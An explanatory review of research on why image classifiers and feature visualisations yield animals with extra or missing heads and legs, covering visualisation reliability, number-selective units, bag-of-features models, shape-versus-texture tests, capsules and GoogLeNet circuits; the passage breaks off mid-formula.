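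The failures included many of the pictures for dog breeds, which showed blobs of texture instead of an animal on four legs. The researchers suspected the training photographs, because only 4% of those for Irish terriers showed the dog in a standard view, compared with 31% for table lamps and 49% for bramblings, a kind of finch.

The researchers moved the standard views of Irish terriers into a separate category, added altered copies to bring it up to about 1,300 pictures, and did the same for four other categories. A classifier trained with these extra categories then had one unit for standard views of the terrier and another for the remaining photographs. The pictures generated for the standard-view unit showed a terrier standing on its feet, while those for the other unit resembled the earlier blobs. The missing legs therefore seem to reflect what the unit had learned from its photographs,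 not just a fault in the method. However, standing is a matter of overall shape, so a picture can show a standing terrier without the right number of legs.

Learned generators are still common in visualisation methods. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes Stable Diffusion draw a picture that strongly activates a unit in a classifier. *Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao and Wang, 2026) combines a diffusion model with another kind of generator to produce realistic pictures without optimising each one separately. As these generators improve, it gets harder to tell what the target network contributes, a problem *Feature Visualization* raised in 2017. If a diffusion model has learned from photographs that dogs have one head, a picture of a normal dog may reveal more about the diffusion model than about the classifier.

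### How other settings add or remove parts

The rules that shape the picture can also introduce extra parts. *Feature Visualization* describes a diversity term, which a researcher adds when making several pictures for the same target. For each picture $a$, the program computes a table $G_a$ with the entries

$$G_{i,j}=\sum_{x,y} f_i(x,y)\,f_j(x,y),$$

where $f_i(x,y)$ is the response of feature map $i$ at position $(x,y)$. An entry is large when two maps respond strongly in the same places. The diversity term lowers the total when the tables for different pictures are similar, so it pushes the pictures apart.

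A diversity term, which makes the pictures for one unit differ from each other, can correct a mistaken impression of what the unit responds to. One unit in GoogLeNet seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads, because its picture contained eyes and curved edges. With the diversity term, some of the pictures had no eyes, and the unit turned out to respond mostly to fur. It even responded to a spoon with a similar colour and texture. But the diversity term can also add unrelated details, and *Feature Visualization* gives eyes as an example. An extra eye may therefore be there only to make one picture different from the others.

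Repeated parts still appear in pictures made from newer networks. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) compares two established methods with a new one that imitates the network's responses to real photographs instead of maximising a response. The new method records how strongly each feature map responds across 50 real photographs of the category, then adjusts the picture until its responses have a similar distribution. It checks this by sorting the responses in each map from weakest to strongest and comparing the sorted lists. If real photographs produce strong "dog face" responses at 7 of 49 positions, a picture with strong responses at 20 positions is a poor match.

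ResNet-50 assigned 21% and 29% of the pictures made by the two established methods to the intended category, but 99.9% of those made by the new method. CLIP, an OpenAI network that matches pictures with text, recognised 7% and 13% of the established methods' pictures, 67% of the new ones and 69% of real photographs. In a study with 58 people, participants also found the new pictures easier to understand.

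Cropping may have contributed to the repetition in the older methods' pictures. At each step, these methods optimised randomly chosen crops, averaging about a quarter of the picture's size, rather than the whole picture. To score highly in every crop, a picture needs something recognisable in every region, and repeating the object is an easy way to achieve this.

*VITAL*'s success doesn't show that ResNet-50 encodes how many faces a dog has, because the 50 photographs supply the right amount of each feature. Sorting also discards position, so two small faces that excite three or four positions each could match the photographs about as well as one face that excites seven. The method has trouble with complex arrangements, and Görgün and colleagues report unrealistic structure in their pictures of a Persian cat and a husky.

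Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, obtained coherent pictures without a trained generator or reference photographs. They built each picture as a sum of layers, from a single patch of colour to a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, and adjusted all the layers together to make the picture match a text according to CLIP. A change to a coarse layer affects a large area, so one large object forms more easily. When they adjusted the pixels directly, they got meaningless patterns. The structure of the pictures must therefore have come largely from CLIP, although the procedure determined whether that structure appeared.

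Fort and Whitaker still had to discourage duplicates. They steered the program away from the text "multiple exposure" to stop images from overlapping, and for pictures of flags they also added "cohesive single subject" as a target. If such prompts work, CLIP must carry some information about whether a picture has a single subject, even though an ordinary text target doesn't make the program use it. But CLIP was trained on captions, which can mention number and arrangement, so a classifier trained on ImageNet labels may not carry the same information.

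### How far the pictures can be trusted

All these arguments assume that optimised pictures reveal how a network handles photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, challenged that assumption by building networks whose visualisations were unrelated to their normal behaviour. They gave GoogLeNet a small circuit that detects whether the input is a photograph or an optimised picture. The circuit passes on the response of one unit, such as the unit for feathers, if the input is a photograph, and the response of another, such as the unit for doughnuts, if it is an optimised picture. A researcher who visualised the "feather" unit would therefore see a doughnut. The team could also make the visualisations show the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

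The researchers also examined an unaltered GoogLeNet, because nobody had tampered with the networks that produced the ostrich heads. They made an optimised picture for each category and compared the responses it caused in every layer with those caused by photographs. A score of 1 meant that a picture resembled photographs of its own category as closely as those photographs resembled one another, and 0 meant that it resembled them no more than photographs of other categories did. The optimised pictures scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third.

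Geirhos and colleagues concluded that such pictures do not explain how a network processes photographs. The finding weakens both sides of this dispute. If ostrich heads without bodies are poor evidence that a network ignores anatomy, a well-formed ostrich made by a similar method is also poor evidence that the network has learned anatomy. They tested only the method from *Feature Visualization*, though, and pictures made with a learned generator might explain more.

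Geirhos and colleagues also proved that even if someone knows a function's highest and lowest values and the inputs that produce them, its values for other inputs can be almost anything. Suppose one unit responds a little more with each added head, up to five, and another responds equally weakly to one, two, three or four heads but strongly to five. The same five-headed picture maximises both, yet only the first unit distinguishes one head from two. Better regularisers can't remove this ambiguity, because it comes from looking only at the extremes. They recommend using these pictures to find hypotheses and other methods to test them.

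The number of heads in a published picture may also depend partly on which results the researchers preferred. Nguyen and colleagues chose the generator settings that gave the best-looking pictures, and found no correlation between how strongly a unit responded and how recognisable its picture was. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports something similar for a network that predicts brain activity. In several runs targeting a face-responsive brain region, the picture with the highest predicted response was not clearly the most face-like. The paper recommends choosing representative pictures by inspection, which is sensible for finding a clear illustration but allows researchers' preferences to influence which pictures are published.

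*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) measured how much people learn from such pictures. The researchers took photographs that strongly excited a unit in GoogLeNet and made two copies of each, using a square to cover a different part in each copy. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the unit more. To do this well, they had to work out which part of the photograph excited the unit, such as a dog's eye or its whole face. The experiment included 323 people recruited online, and different groups saw different kinds of reference pictures.

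People who saw nine pictures optimised to excite the unit chose correctly 68% of the time. Those who saw ordinary photographs that strongly excited it, or other kinds of reference pictures, were right 66% to 67% of the time, which is not a meaningful difference. With no reference pictures, people were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two of the researchers who took the test did slightly better with photographs (73%) than with optimised pictures (69%). Optimised pictures gave people some useful information about which part of an image a unit responds to, but no more than ordinary photographs did.

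## The view that networks carry approximate number without being taught it

Optimised pictures show only extreme responses, so a more direct way to test whether a network registers number is to show it plain images with known numbers of items and record how its units respond. Researchers who did this with dots found units that seemed to respond most strongly to particular numbers, although nobody had trained the networks to count. They still disagree about whether such units amount to a sense of number.

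### How to find a number-selective unit

Number is hard to isolate because it usually changes along with simpler properties of an image. Twenty dots cover more of an image than ten dots of the same size, and they either spread wider or sit closer together. A unit that responds to the total area of the dots would therefore seem to respond to number.

Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, dealt with this with three sets of images modelled on those from experiments with monkeys. In the standard set, every dot had a radius of about 7 pixels. In the second, the dots always covered 1,200 pixels in total, and the average distance between them stayed between 90 and 100 pixels. The third mixed circles, ellipses, rectangles and triangles, and whenever there were more than four items, the outline around the whole group was a pentagon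 of constant circumference. Each set contained seven images for each of 16 numbers (1 and the even numbers from 2 to 30), for 336 images in all.

The researchers then ran a two-way analysis of variance on each unit. This test splits the unit's response to image $k$ of set $s$, showing $n$ items, into

$$y_{nsk}=\mu+\alpha_n+\beta_s+\gamma_{ns}+\varepsilon_{nsk}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the unit's average response, $\alpha_n$ is the effect of the number of items, and $\beta_s$ is the effect of the set. The interaction $\gamma_{ns}$ allows the effect of number to differ between sets, and $\varepsilon_{nsk}$ is the remaining variation from image to image. For each effect, the test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing differences at least as large as those observed if the effect were zero. A unit counted as number-selective if the p-value was below 0.01 for number and above 0.01 for both the set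 and the interaction.

### Units that resemble monkey neurons

Nasr and colleagues had trained their convolutional network on ImageNet, and it classified 49.9% of new photographs correctly. They removed the layers that compute the class scores and examined the last convolutional layer, which has 768 feature maps of 7 by 7 positions. Of its 37,632 units, 3,601 (9.6%) passed the test.

Each of these units responded most to a particular number of items, and its response weakened as the number moved further from that one. More than half responded most to one or two items, and only 19 responded most to 22. The response curves were lopsided and grew wider for larger numbers on an ordinary scale, but were roughly symmetrical and equally wide on a logarithmic scale. The units' responses therefore depend on the ratio between numbers, so 10 and 20 are about as different as 5 and 10. Number-selective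 neurons in monkeys' brains have similar curves, and in animals with no training in number they make up a similar share of the neurons recorded.

To see whether the units carried enough information for a decision, the researchers fed their responses to a second, much smaller network and trained it to judge whether two images showed the same number of dots. It judged 81% of new pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. When the numbers differed, one was 0.4, 0.7, 1.3 or 1.6 times the other, so the network might have to tell 20 dots from 14 or 26, but not from 21. The small network learned to make this judgement from correct answers, although the responses it relied on were not taught.

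### The objection about sample size

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, argued that 336 images were far too few to test 37,632 units. They repeated the analysis with 5 to 100 images for each combination of number and set. The share of number-selective units fell to about 2% with 20 images and to zero with 80. They also ran the original test on an untrained network with random weights. In that network, 12.8% of the units were classed as number-selective, more than in the trained network, and their response curves also resembled those of monkey neurons. Zhang and Wu concluded that the number-selective units were a product of the small sample.

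The fall to zero is a serious problem for the claim that these units respond to number alone, but it is weaker evidence that they don't respond to number at all. If number affected none of the units, about 1% of them, or 376, should pass a threshold of 0.01 by chance, but 3,601 did. The estimate of 376 is rough because the test assumes well-behaved scatter and many units in such networks are silent most of the time. More images would also disqualify units for another reason.

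Suppose a unit's average response is 10.0 to one set of images and 10.3 to another, with a standard deviation of 2 across images in each set. With seven images per combination, each set has 112 images, and the difference between the sets is only 1.1 standard errors. A p-value below 0.01 requires about 2.6 standard errors, so the difference is not significant and the unit passes. With 80 images per combination, each set has 1,280 images and the same difference is 3.8 standard errors, so the unit fails. The unit itself has not changed, and its response to number may be just as strong. Zhang and Wu did not report which of the three conditions the units failed.

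In their next experiment, they trained a network with the same design on 9,600 dot images labelled with the correct number. On new images of the same kind, it gave the right number 95.6% of the time, and about 60% of its units still counted as number-selective at 100 images per combination. When the dots varied 50% more in size, none of its units counted as number-selective and its accuracy fell to 64.2%, so it had partly relied on the dot sizes in its training images. Yet 64.2% is about ten times what guessing among 16 numbers would achieve, and the network remained very accurate for one, two and four dots. A network can evidently carry a good deal of information about number even when none of its units pass the test for number selectivity.

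*CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity* (Brandes, Groot and Alhama, 2025) found the same mismatch with pictures of everyday objects. The researchers trained one network to name objects such as bottles, milk cartons and doughnuts, and another to report how many there were. In a test with 16,000 images, 147 units (0.39%) were number-selective in the network trained on objects, but only 19 (0.05%) in the network trained on number. Yet the network trained on number classified number fairly well, scoring 0.64 for familiar objects, where 1 is perfect. The object network did poorly at this, even when the researchers trained a separate readout on each of its layers.

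A readout is a small additional model, often just a weighted sum, trained to predict a quantity from a network's responses. It can combine weak signals from thousands of units, none of which has to be selective on its own. According to Brandes and colleagues, *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity* (Chapalain, Thirion and Eger, 2024) even got better readings of number from an object-trained network after excluding its number-selective units. That network did encode number across different objects and scenes in photorealistic images. Brandes and colleagues think their own result may differ because their readout had a harder task, distinguishing 16 closely spaced numbers, while Chapalain's had to distinguish only six widely spaced ones.

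### Number in networks that have learned nothing

Zhang and Wu argued that a test must be bad if it finds a number sense in an untrained network with random weights. A group at KAIST, a South Korean university, treated a similar observation as a discovery. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2020), they shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer of a trained AlexNet, which destroyed whatever the filters had learned, and still found units tuned to number. Gwangsu Kim and colleagues published a fuller study of randomly initialised networks in 2021. KAIST presented it as evidence that innate abilities can arise from the layered wiring of a visual system before any learning, which would help explain why newborn animals can tell larger groups from smaller ones.

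The proposed mechanism needs only two simpler kinds of unit in earlier layers, one whose response rises with the number of items and one whose response falls. For example, the rising response might equal the number of dots $n$ up to 10 and then stay at 10, while the falling response is $30-n$. If a later unit gives the rising response twice the weight of the falling one, its total input is 31 for one dot, 40 for ten and 20 for thirty. The later unit therefore responds most strongly to ten dots, without any part of the network counting them.

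It is not surprising that random filters produce responses that rise with number, because the controls leave at least one simple cue in place. If $n$ equal dots cover a fixed total area $A$, the combined length of their edges is

$$2\sqrt{\pi A n}.$$

With the total dot area of 1,200 pixels that Nasr and colleagues used, one dot has about 123 pixels of edge and thirty dots have about 673. In their standard set, where dots stay the same size as their number increases, edge length grows even faster. A random filter that responds to edges will therefore tend to give a larger total response when there are more dots. This doesn't explain every number-selective unit, but it shows why tuning to the number of dots is weak evidence that a network treats dots as separate things.

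Properties other than number also turn up in random weights. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* describes units selective for faces, and others for 39 of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, in networks that had not been trained on any images. A network with tens of thousands of random filters has many chances to contain one that suits a given test.

Training seems to change how the units respond. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, a follow-up to the 2019 experiment, also found many number-selective units before training. Most of these preferred numbers near the ends of the range, as expected of units whose responses simply rise or fall with number, and their responses were more variable than those in the trained network. After training, more units peaked at numbers in between.

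### What training adds

In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (November 2026), Cho, Lee and colleagues tested whether training on photographs gives a network anything beyond what its random weights already provide. They compared 12 network designs before and after training on ImageNet. In AlexNet, a readout using 256 number-selective units judged which of two images had more dots. It was right 84.5% of the time before training and 85.4% after.

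The trained and untrained AlexNet did differ on a harder task. The researchers used images with white and black dots and trained a readout to pick which of two images had the higher proportion of white dots. Usually that image also has more white dots, but the two cues can conflict. An image with four white dots out of six has a higher proportion than one with six out of twelve, but fewer white dots. Children find such cases difficult, and younger children do little better than chance. On conflicting pairs, the untrained network scored 49.9%, no better than guessing, and the trained one scored 60.6%. When the cues agreed, training made little difference (76.9% and 78.9%).

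All 12 designs did better on conflicting pairs after training, and several improved far more than AlexNet. The figures for four are below. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a non-convolutional network that divides the image into patches. Here the readouts use the whole layer instead of 256 selected units, so AlexNet's scores for comparing numbers are higher than those above.

| Accuracy before → after training | Exact number from 1 to 30 | Which image has more dots | Higher proportion when cues conflict |
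|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 21% → 29% | 93% → 96% | 50% → 61% |
| ResNet-50 | 17% → 28% | 91% → 96% | 50% → 82% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 3% → 30% | 59% → 96% | 38% → 93% |
| ViT-B/16 | 6% → 31% | 97% → 98% | 62% → 95% |
| Guessing | 3% | 50% | 50% |

The similarity before and after training is thus partly specific to AlexNet and a few other designs. An untrained EfficientNet could barely identify which image had more dots. Whether number can be read from random weights depends on how the network is built, so it is harder to regard this as a general property of layered visual systems.

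To explain the gain, Cho and colleagues treated a layer's responses to an image as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. They worked out which directions the point moves in when the number of dots changes and when the proportion changes. In the untrained AlexNet, the closest number and proportion directions were 5.8 degrees apart, so along them a change in number and a change in proportion had nearly the same effect on the responses. Training widened the angle to 31.6 degrees. The angle grew in all 12 designs, though in one by less than a degree, and the responses to different combinations of number and proportion also overlapped less.

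The researchers then altered the responses of trained networks. When they made the clouds of responses overlap more, the readouts became less accurate. Widening the angle hardly affected accuracy, but deleting the directions that carried one quantity then did less damage to the readout for the other.

This separation required neither category labels nor photographs. It also appeared in networks that had learned to recognise two altered copies of the same photograph as a pair, and in networks trained the same way on computer-generated patterns. But these networks were no better than the untrained AlexNet at giving the exact number. Training on ImageNet with randomly shuffled labels reduced accuracy for the exact number from 21.4% to 4.9%.

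Accuracy on pairs with conflicting cues can also be misleading. A network trained on images of pure noise got 72.5% of these pairs right, more than the ImageNet-trained AlexNet, but only 52.3% of the pairs in which the cues agreed. Its readout was evidently biased towards the image with fewer white dots rather than responding to proportion.

The paper by Cho and colleagues does not cite Zhang and Wu and only partly answers their objection. Cho and colleagues identified number-selective units using the same kind of test with the same threshold, and did not state how many images they used per condition. Their figures for the share of such units, 7.7% before training and 5.7% after, are therefore still open to the objection. The main results avoid it because they come from 18,000 images and, in most cases, from readouts that use every unit in the layer. The researchers tested these readouts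 on images not used to fit them, and a pattern that arose by accident in one set of images would not predict the number of dots in another. For AlexNet, they also repeated the comparison in 20 separately initialised networks. The individual number detectors remain doubtful, but the responses of a whole layer do carry approximate number.

### Networks that learn to redraw what they see

Other experiments used networks that learn without labels by modelling the images themselves. *Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines* (Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues, 2019) trained 144 such networks on clouds of dots, then added a readout to judge which of two clouds had more dots. Forty people did the same task. The number, size and spacing of the dots varied independently, so the researchers could calculate how much each affected the judgements.

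After a single pass through the images, the networks' judgements followed the combined perimeter of the dots more closely than the number of dots. After 200 passes, number was the best predictor of their judgements, as it was for people, although size and spacing still had some influence. This fits the idea that an inexperienced network first relies on something like total edge length, and that learning makes number easier to separate from it.

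D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense*, examined how such a signal depends on the amount of information a network can hold. They used variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and then reconstruct the image from it. Theirs had a code of 256 numbers and learned from 50,000 images of 1 to 50 black squares, whose total area stayed about the same. Training minimised

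$$D+\beta\,\lvert R-C\rvert,$$

where $D$ is the error in the reconstruction, $R$ the amount of information in the code, $C$ the capacity the researchers allowed and $\beta$ the penalty for departing from it. They tried 14 capacities, from 50 to 5,000 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). By their estimate, 511 nats are enough to specify the position and size of 50 squares.

A readout that took a weighted sum of the code had an average error of 1.71 squares at the highest capacity and 5.08 at the lowest. A version of the high-capacity network that also received the correct numbers during training had an error of 0.80, so learning without labels got fairly close.

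The Weber fraction measures the same precision and allows comparison with people. In the standard model, a fraction of $w$ means that estimates of $n$ items scatter around $n$ with a standard deviation of $wn$. The high-capacity network had a fraction of 0.11, slightly better than is typical for adults, and the low-capacity network had a fraction of 0.39. The standard model predicts that someone with a fraction of 0.11 would be right about 92% of the time when comparing four items with five, but only about 60% of the time when comparing 24 with 25.

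This is strong evidence that a network can come to encode number without being given any numbers, but the conditions were favourable. The images contained only squares that never overlapped, and a network that must redraw every square has to preserve where each one is, and therefore how many there are. A classifier trained on ImageNet doesn't have to keep track of separate objects in this way. D'Amato and colleagues also retrained the readout whenever they changed the sizes or spread of the squares, so those tests show that number was still present in the code, but not that one fixed rule could extract it under all those conditions.

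The researchers could also make the network draw a chosen number of squares by steering its code. It was very accurate for small numbers but tended to draw too few squares for large ones, and its errors grew with the number, as they do in animals. The decoder therefore uses the number information in the code.

### From dots to heads and legs

The evidence supports the claim that many networks carry approximate number, but the strange animals raise the question of whether networks can get the exact number. A readout that can tell 10 dots from 20 may be unable to tell 10 from 11, and even after training, the 12 designs that Cho and colleagues tested gave the exact number only 28% to 35% of the time. This matters less for animals, because heads and legs come in small numbers, for which approximate estimates are nearly exact. Zhang and Wu's counting network was most reliable for one, two and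 four dots.

The bigger difficulty is that counting parts per animal requires matching each leg to its dog. A perfect readout of the total would give eight both for two ordinary dogs and for a three-legged dog beside a five-legged one. Dot displays require no such matching, because the dots aren't parts of other objects.

Dots are also easy to pick out because each has a closed outline on a plain background, whereas a leg merges into a body and may overlap another leg. The total length of edge rises with the number of dots, but it is a poor guide to the number of legs on a shaggy dog in long grass. An experiment could test readouts on heads and legs directly, but these studies used dots, squares or whole objects.

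A classifier may also carry information about number without using it to classify. Suppose that for a picture with $n$ heads, one unit's response is $10+n$ and another's is $10-n$. Subtracting the second response from the first and halving the result gives the exact number of heads. But if the class score for "dog" is the sum of the two responses, it is 20 however many heads there are. Someone who studied the readout and someone who studied the score would therefore disagree about whether the network represents the number of heads.

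Real networks also carry information that never reaches their output. In the network that Brandes and colleagues trained only to report number, a readout could identify the type of object from an early layer but not from later ones. An ImageNet classifier might likewise encode the number of heads in an early layer and lose it in later ones, since predicting the labels rarely requires it.

To find out whether a classifier uses its number signal, researchers would have to change that signal and see whether the class scores change, much as D'Amato and colleagues changed a code and looked at what the network drew. Cho and colleagues deleted the directions that carried number, but they measured the effect on their own readouts rather than on the networks' classifications. Nasr and colleagues removed the layers that compute the class scores before showing the network any dots.

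## Do image classifiers check how parts are arranged?

A classifier can't apply the rule "one head per neck" unless it detects how heads and necks fit together. If it detects only which parts are present, it will treat two heads on one neck much like the heads of two dogs standing side by side. If it also detects relations between parts, it can tell these pictures apart, although it may still give both a high score for "dog". Most experiments on this question have moved parts around without adding or removing any, so they test directly whether arrangement matters but only indirectly whether the number of parts does.

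### A classifier that adds up small patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built a classifier that ignores how parts are arranged, to test how well it could perform. They replaced most of ResNet-50's three-wide filters with filters one position wide, which limited the receptive fields to 9, 17 or 33 pixels. The resulting network, BagNet, scores every patch of that size separately for all 1,000 categories and averages the scores over the picture. GoogLeNet also averages, but over units with much wider receptive fields.

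With 33-pixel patches, BagNet's top five guesses included the correct category for 87.6% of test photographs. With 17-pixel patches, they did so for 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, a 17-pixel patch may show little more than an eye or a nose. Some of the most influential patches didn't show the object at all. BagNet often recognised the tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the person holding it up.

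Brendel and Bethge noted that five unconnected wheels would give a network like BagNet more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle. Extra dogs' heads would add evidence for "dog" in the same way. They also tested replacing each patch's score for a category with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 if it didn't. For some thresholds, top-five accuracy stayed within 3 to 4% of the original. In this form, BagNet counts the patches that favour each category and picks the category with the most, but it has no upper limit on how many dog patches a dog should have.

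BagNet shows that a classifier can do well on ImageNet without using the arrangement of parts, but an ordinary network might still use it. To check, Brendel and Bethge covered patches of photographs with their average colour, first separately and then together. Suppose covering a dog's nose lowers the score by 3 and covering a paw lowers it by 2. Covering both must then lower BagNet's score by 5, provided the patches are far enough apart, because BagNet scores them independently. In a network that relates the nose to the paw, the combined drop may not be 5. VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network from 2014, showed little interaction between regions more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more.

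VGG-16's accuracy also fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% when a program scrambled photographs while preserving the overall statistics of the network's feature maps. People found many of the scrambled pictures hard to recognise. But this test favours VGG-16, because the program works by matching the responses of the network's own layers, and the same technique fails with ResNets. The evidence that classifiers treat an image purely as a collection of parts, regardless of arrangement, is therefore strongest for VGG-16 and weaker for later networks.

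### Silhouettes with their parts in the wrong places

A classifier can recognise an animal by its texture instead of its shape, so some researchers removed the texture from their test images. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, had argued that networks become sensitive to shape just by learning to name objects in photographs. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, agreed that networks use the shape of small stretches of outline, but disputed that they use the shape of the whole object. They showed 40 black silhouettes to VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16. The network's top five answers included the correct name for 13 of the 20 manufactured objects and 7 of the 20 animals.

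They then took six silhouettes that VGG-19 classified correctly (a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin) and made two altered versions of each. One had its parts rearranged, with most of the local outline intact. The other kept the overall shape but had a saw-toothed edge.

| Silhouettes | VGG-19, correct name in top five | People, one second to look | People, unlimited time |
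|---|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23% | 37% |
| Jagged edge | 0 of 6 | 92% | 97% |

VGG-19 sometimes classified the jagged silhouettes as curly-haired dogs such as poodles. Baker and colleagues concluded that such networks do not represent global shape at all, but six pictures, only one of which showed an animal, are weak evidence for so broad a claim. A top-five measure can also miss a loss of confidence. The probability of the correct name was on average 2.26 times higher for the intact silhouettes than for the rearranged ones, so the arrangement made some difference to VGG-19.

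In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape* (2022), Baker and Elder used only animals. They made figures they called Frankensteins by cutting each silhouette in half horizontally, flipping the lower half and rejoining the pieces. A Frankenstein can have its front legs under its hindquarters, but it still has one head and four legs. According to *MindSet* (2024), a collection of psychological tests for neural networks, people did much worse with Frankensteins than with whole animals, while the networks did about equally well with both. Changes meant to make the networks more like the brain did not make them sensitive to the arrangement, according to an announcement from York University, where Elder works.

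Later researchers pointed out that flipping half a silhouette changes little if the animal is roughly symmetrical. But people found the Frankensteins harder to identify, so the change must usually have been noticeable. The experiment is good evidence that the tested networks named animals without relying on whether the legs matched the body above them. It can't show whether a fifth leg would have mattered, because every Frankenstein had the normal number of legs.

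### Texture, shape and scrambled photographs

The best-known explanation for these results is that convolutional networks rely more on texture than on shape. In a 2019 study, Robert Geirhos and others made pictures that combined the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People nearly always identified the object by its outline. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) puts the networks' texture bias at 57.1% to 82.8%, depending on their design.

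*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) found several faults in that test. The elephant skin covered the background as well as the cat, so a network that adds up evidence over the whole picture received far more evidence for "elephant" than for "cat". The "texture" also included colour and pieces of outline. People answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

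Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs in 16 broad categories, most chosen because a ResNet-50 classified them with very high confidence. To disrupt the arrangement of parts, they cut each photograph into a grid of squares and shuffled them. A three-by-three grid gives squares about 75 pixels wide, which can hold a whole head. In a six-by-six grid, the squares are about 37 pixels wide, so the cuts often go through the head. To reduce texture, they smoothed surfaces while keeping strong edges. Twenty people saw the same pictures, each for a fifth of a second.

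| Share of normal accuracy kept | Shuffled, 3 by 3 | Shuffled, 6 by 6 | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (newer convolutional network) | 95% | 65% | 93% |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% |
| CLIP (vision transformer trained with captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% |

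Smoothing the texture harmed the basic ResNet-50 much less than cutting the picture into small squares did, so Burgert and colleagues concluded that the network relies mostly on local shape. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design, so the difference between 28% and 62% must come from training rather than from convolution itself. A newer design doesn't guarantee improvement either, since EfficientNet kept only 24%.

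The fall to 28% doesn't prove that ResNet-50 uses relations between distant parts. A patch 33 pixels wide fits inside a 37-pixel square at only about 2% of possible positions, so this shuffle would disrupt BagNet as well. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the squares, which can mislead a network even if it ignores arrangement.

The human results with the larger squares matter most for the animals with too many heads. People know that a dog's head belongs on its neck, yet they kept 97% of their accuracy when the head could be anywhere in the picture, because they could recognise the dog from its head without the other parts being in order. A network that keeps 94% of its accuracy may likewise have information about arrangement that it doesn't need for this task. This reservation applies less strongly to the rearranged silhouettes, because people struggled with those.

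### Hinton's objection to pooling

Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer, blamed pooling for the loss of information about how parts are arranged, and in 2014 called its use a big mistake. A single max-pooling step blurs positions only slightly, but after several the network may retain only the rough positions of the nose and mouth. Hinton argued that recognising an object properly requires the precise spatial relations between its parts.

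In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton proposed an alternative in 2017. A capsule is a group of units whose outputs together form an arrow, or vector. The length of the arrow says how likely it is that a part is present, and its direction encodes properties such as the part's position, size and tilt. Each capsule for a part predicts the properties of the whole object. If $u_i$ is the output of the capsule for part $i$, its prediction for object $j$ is

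$$\hat u_{j|i}=W_{ij}u_i,$$

where the network learns the table of weights $W_{ij}$ during training. A left-facing head might predict a left-facing dog whose body is to the right of the head. The capsule for the whole dog adds up the predictions,

$$s_j=\sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat u_{j|i},$$

and shortens the resulting arrow so that its length is below 1. Predictions that agree produce a long arrow, and those that conflict partly cancel. Two arrows of length 1 add up to length 2 if they point the same way, to about 1.4 at a right angle and to 0 if they are opposite. The network then repeats the calculation a few times, raising the weight $c_{ij}$ for parts that agree with the result and lowering it for parts that don't.

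Such a network can represent the relation between a head and a body, but it wouldn't necessarily reject a second head. Imagine a dog with an extra head on its rump, facing backwards. From this head, the network predicts a dog facing the other way, which conflicts with its predictions from the body and the normal head. The repeated calculation therefore gives the extra head less weight, as if it belonged to something else, and the capsule for the dog remains active. If the second head is next to the first and faces the same way, the two predictions nearly agree and may even make the dog capsule more active. The 2017 paper tested the method mainly on handwritten digits, some of them overlapping, so its results don't settle what would happen with animals.

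### Circuits that register where parts are

Pooling can't erase a relation that an earlier unit has detected. If a unit responds only when a head is to the left of a neck, max pooling may blur where that combination is, but a response still means that the head was on the left. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found units of this kind in GoogLeNet (which they call InceptionV1) by examining the weights between its units. They call a group of connected units a circuit.

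One unit in the middle layers responds to cars. Its weights favour windows in the upper part of its receptive field and wheels in the lower part, so a car with its wheels on the roof should excite it less. The weights capture how the parts are arranged, but not how many there should be. If the unit simply adds up the evidence for windows above and wheels below, a third wheel in the lower part raises its response further.

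Another circuit, spanning four layers, recognises dogs' heads. One set of units responds to heads facing left and a mirrored set to heads facing right. A strong response in either set lowers the response in the other. Later units combine the two and respond to a head facing either way. Some intermediate units respond to a head joined to a neck, but only if the head is on the correct side. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had produced this, because the network could have just detected eyes, fur and a snout in any order.

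A simplified version of the circuit shows how it might respond to a second head. Let $L$ be the evidence for a left-facing head and $R$ the evidence for a right-facing one, and let $c$ be the strength of the inhibition. The combined response is

$$\max(0,\,L-cR)+\max(0,\,R-cL).$$

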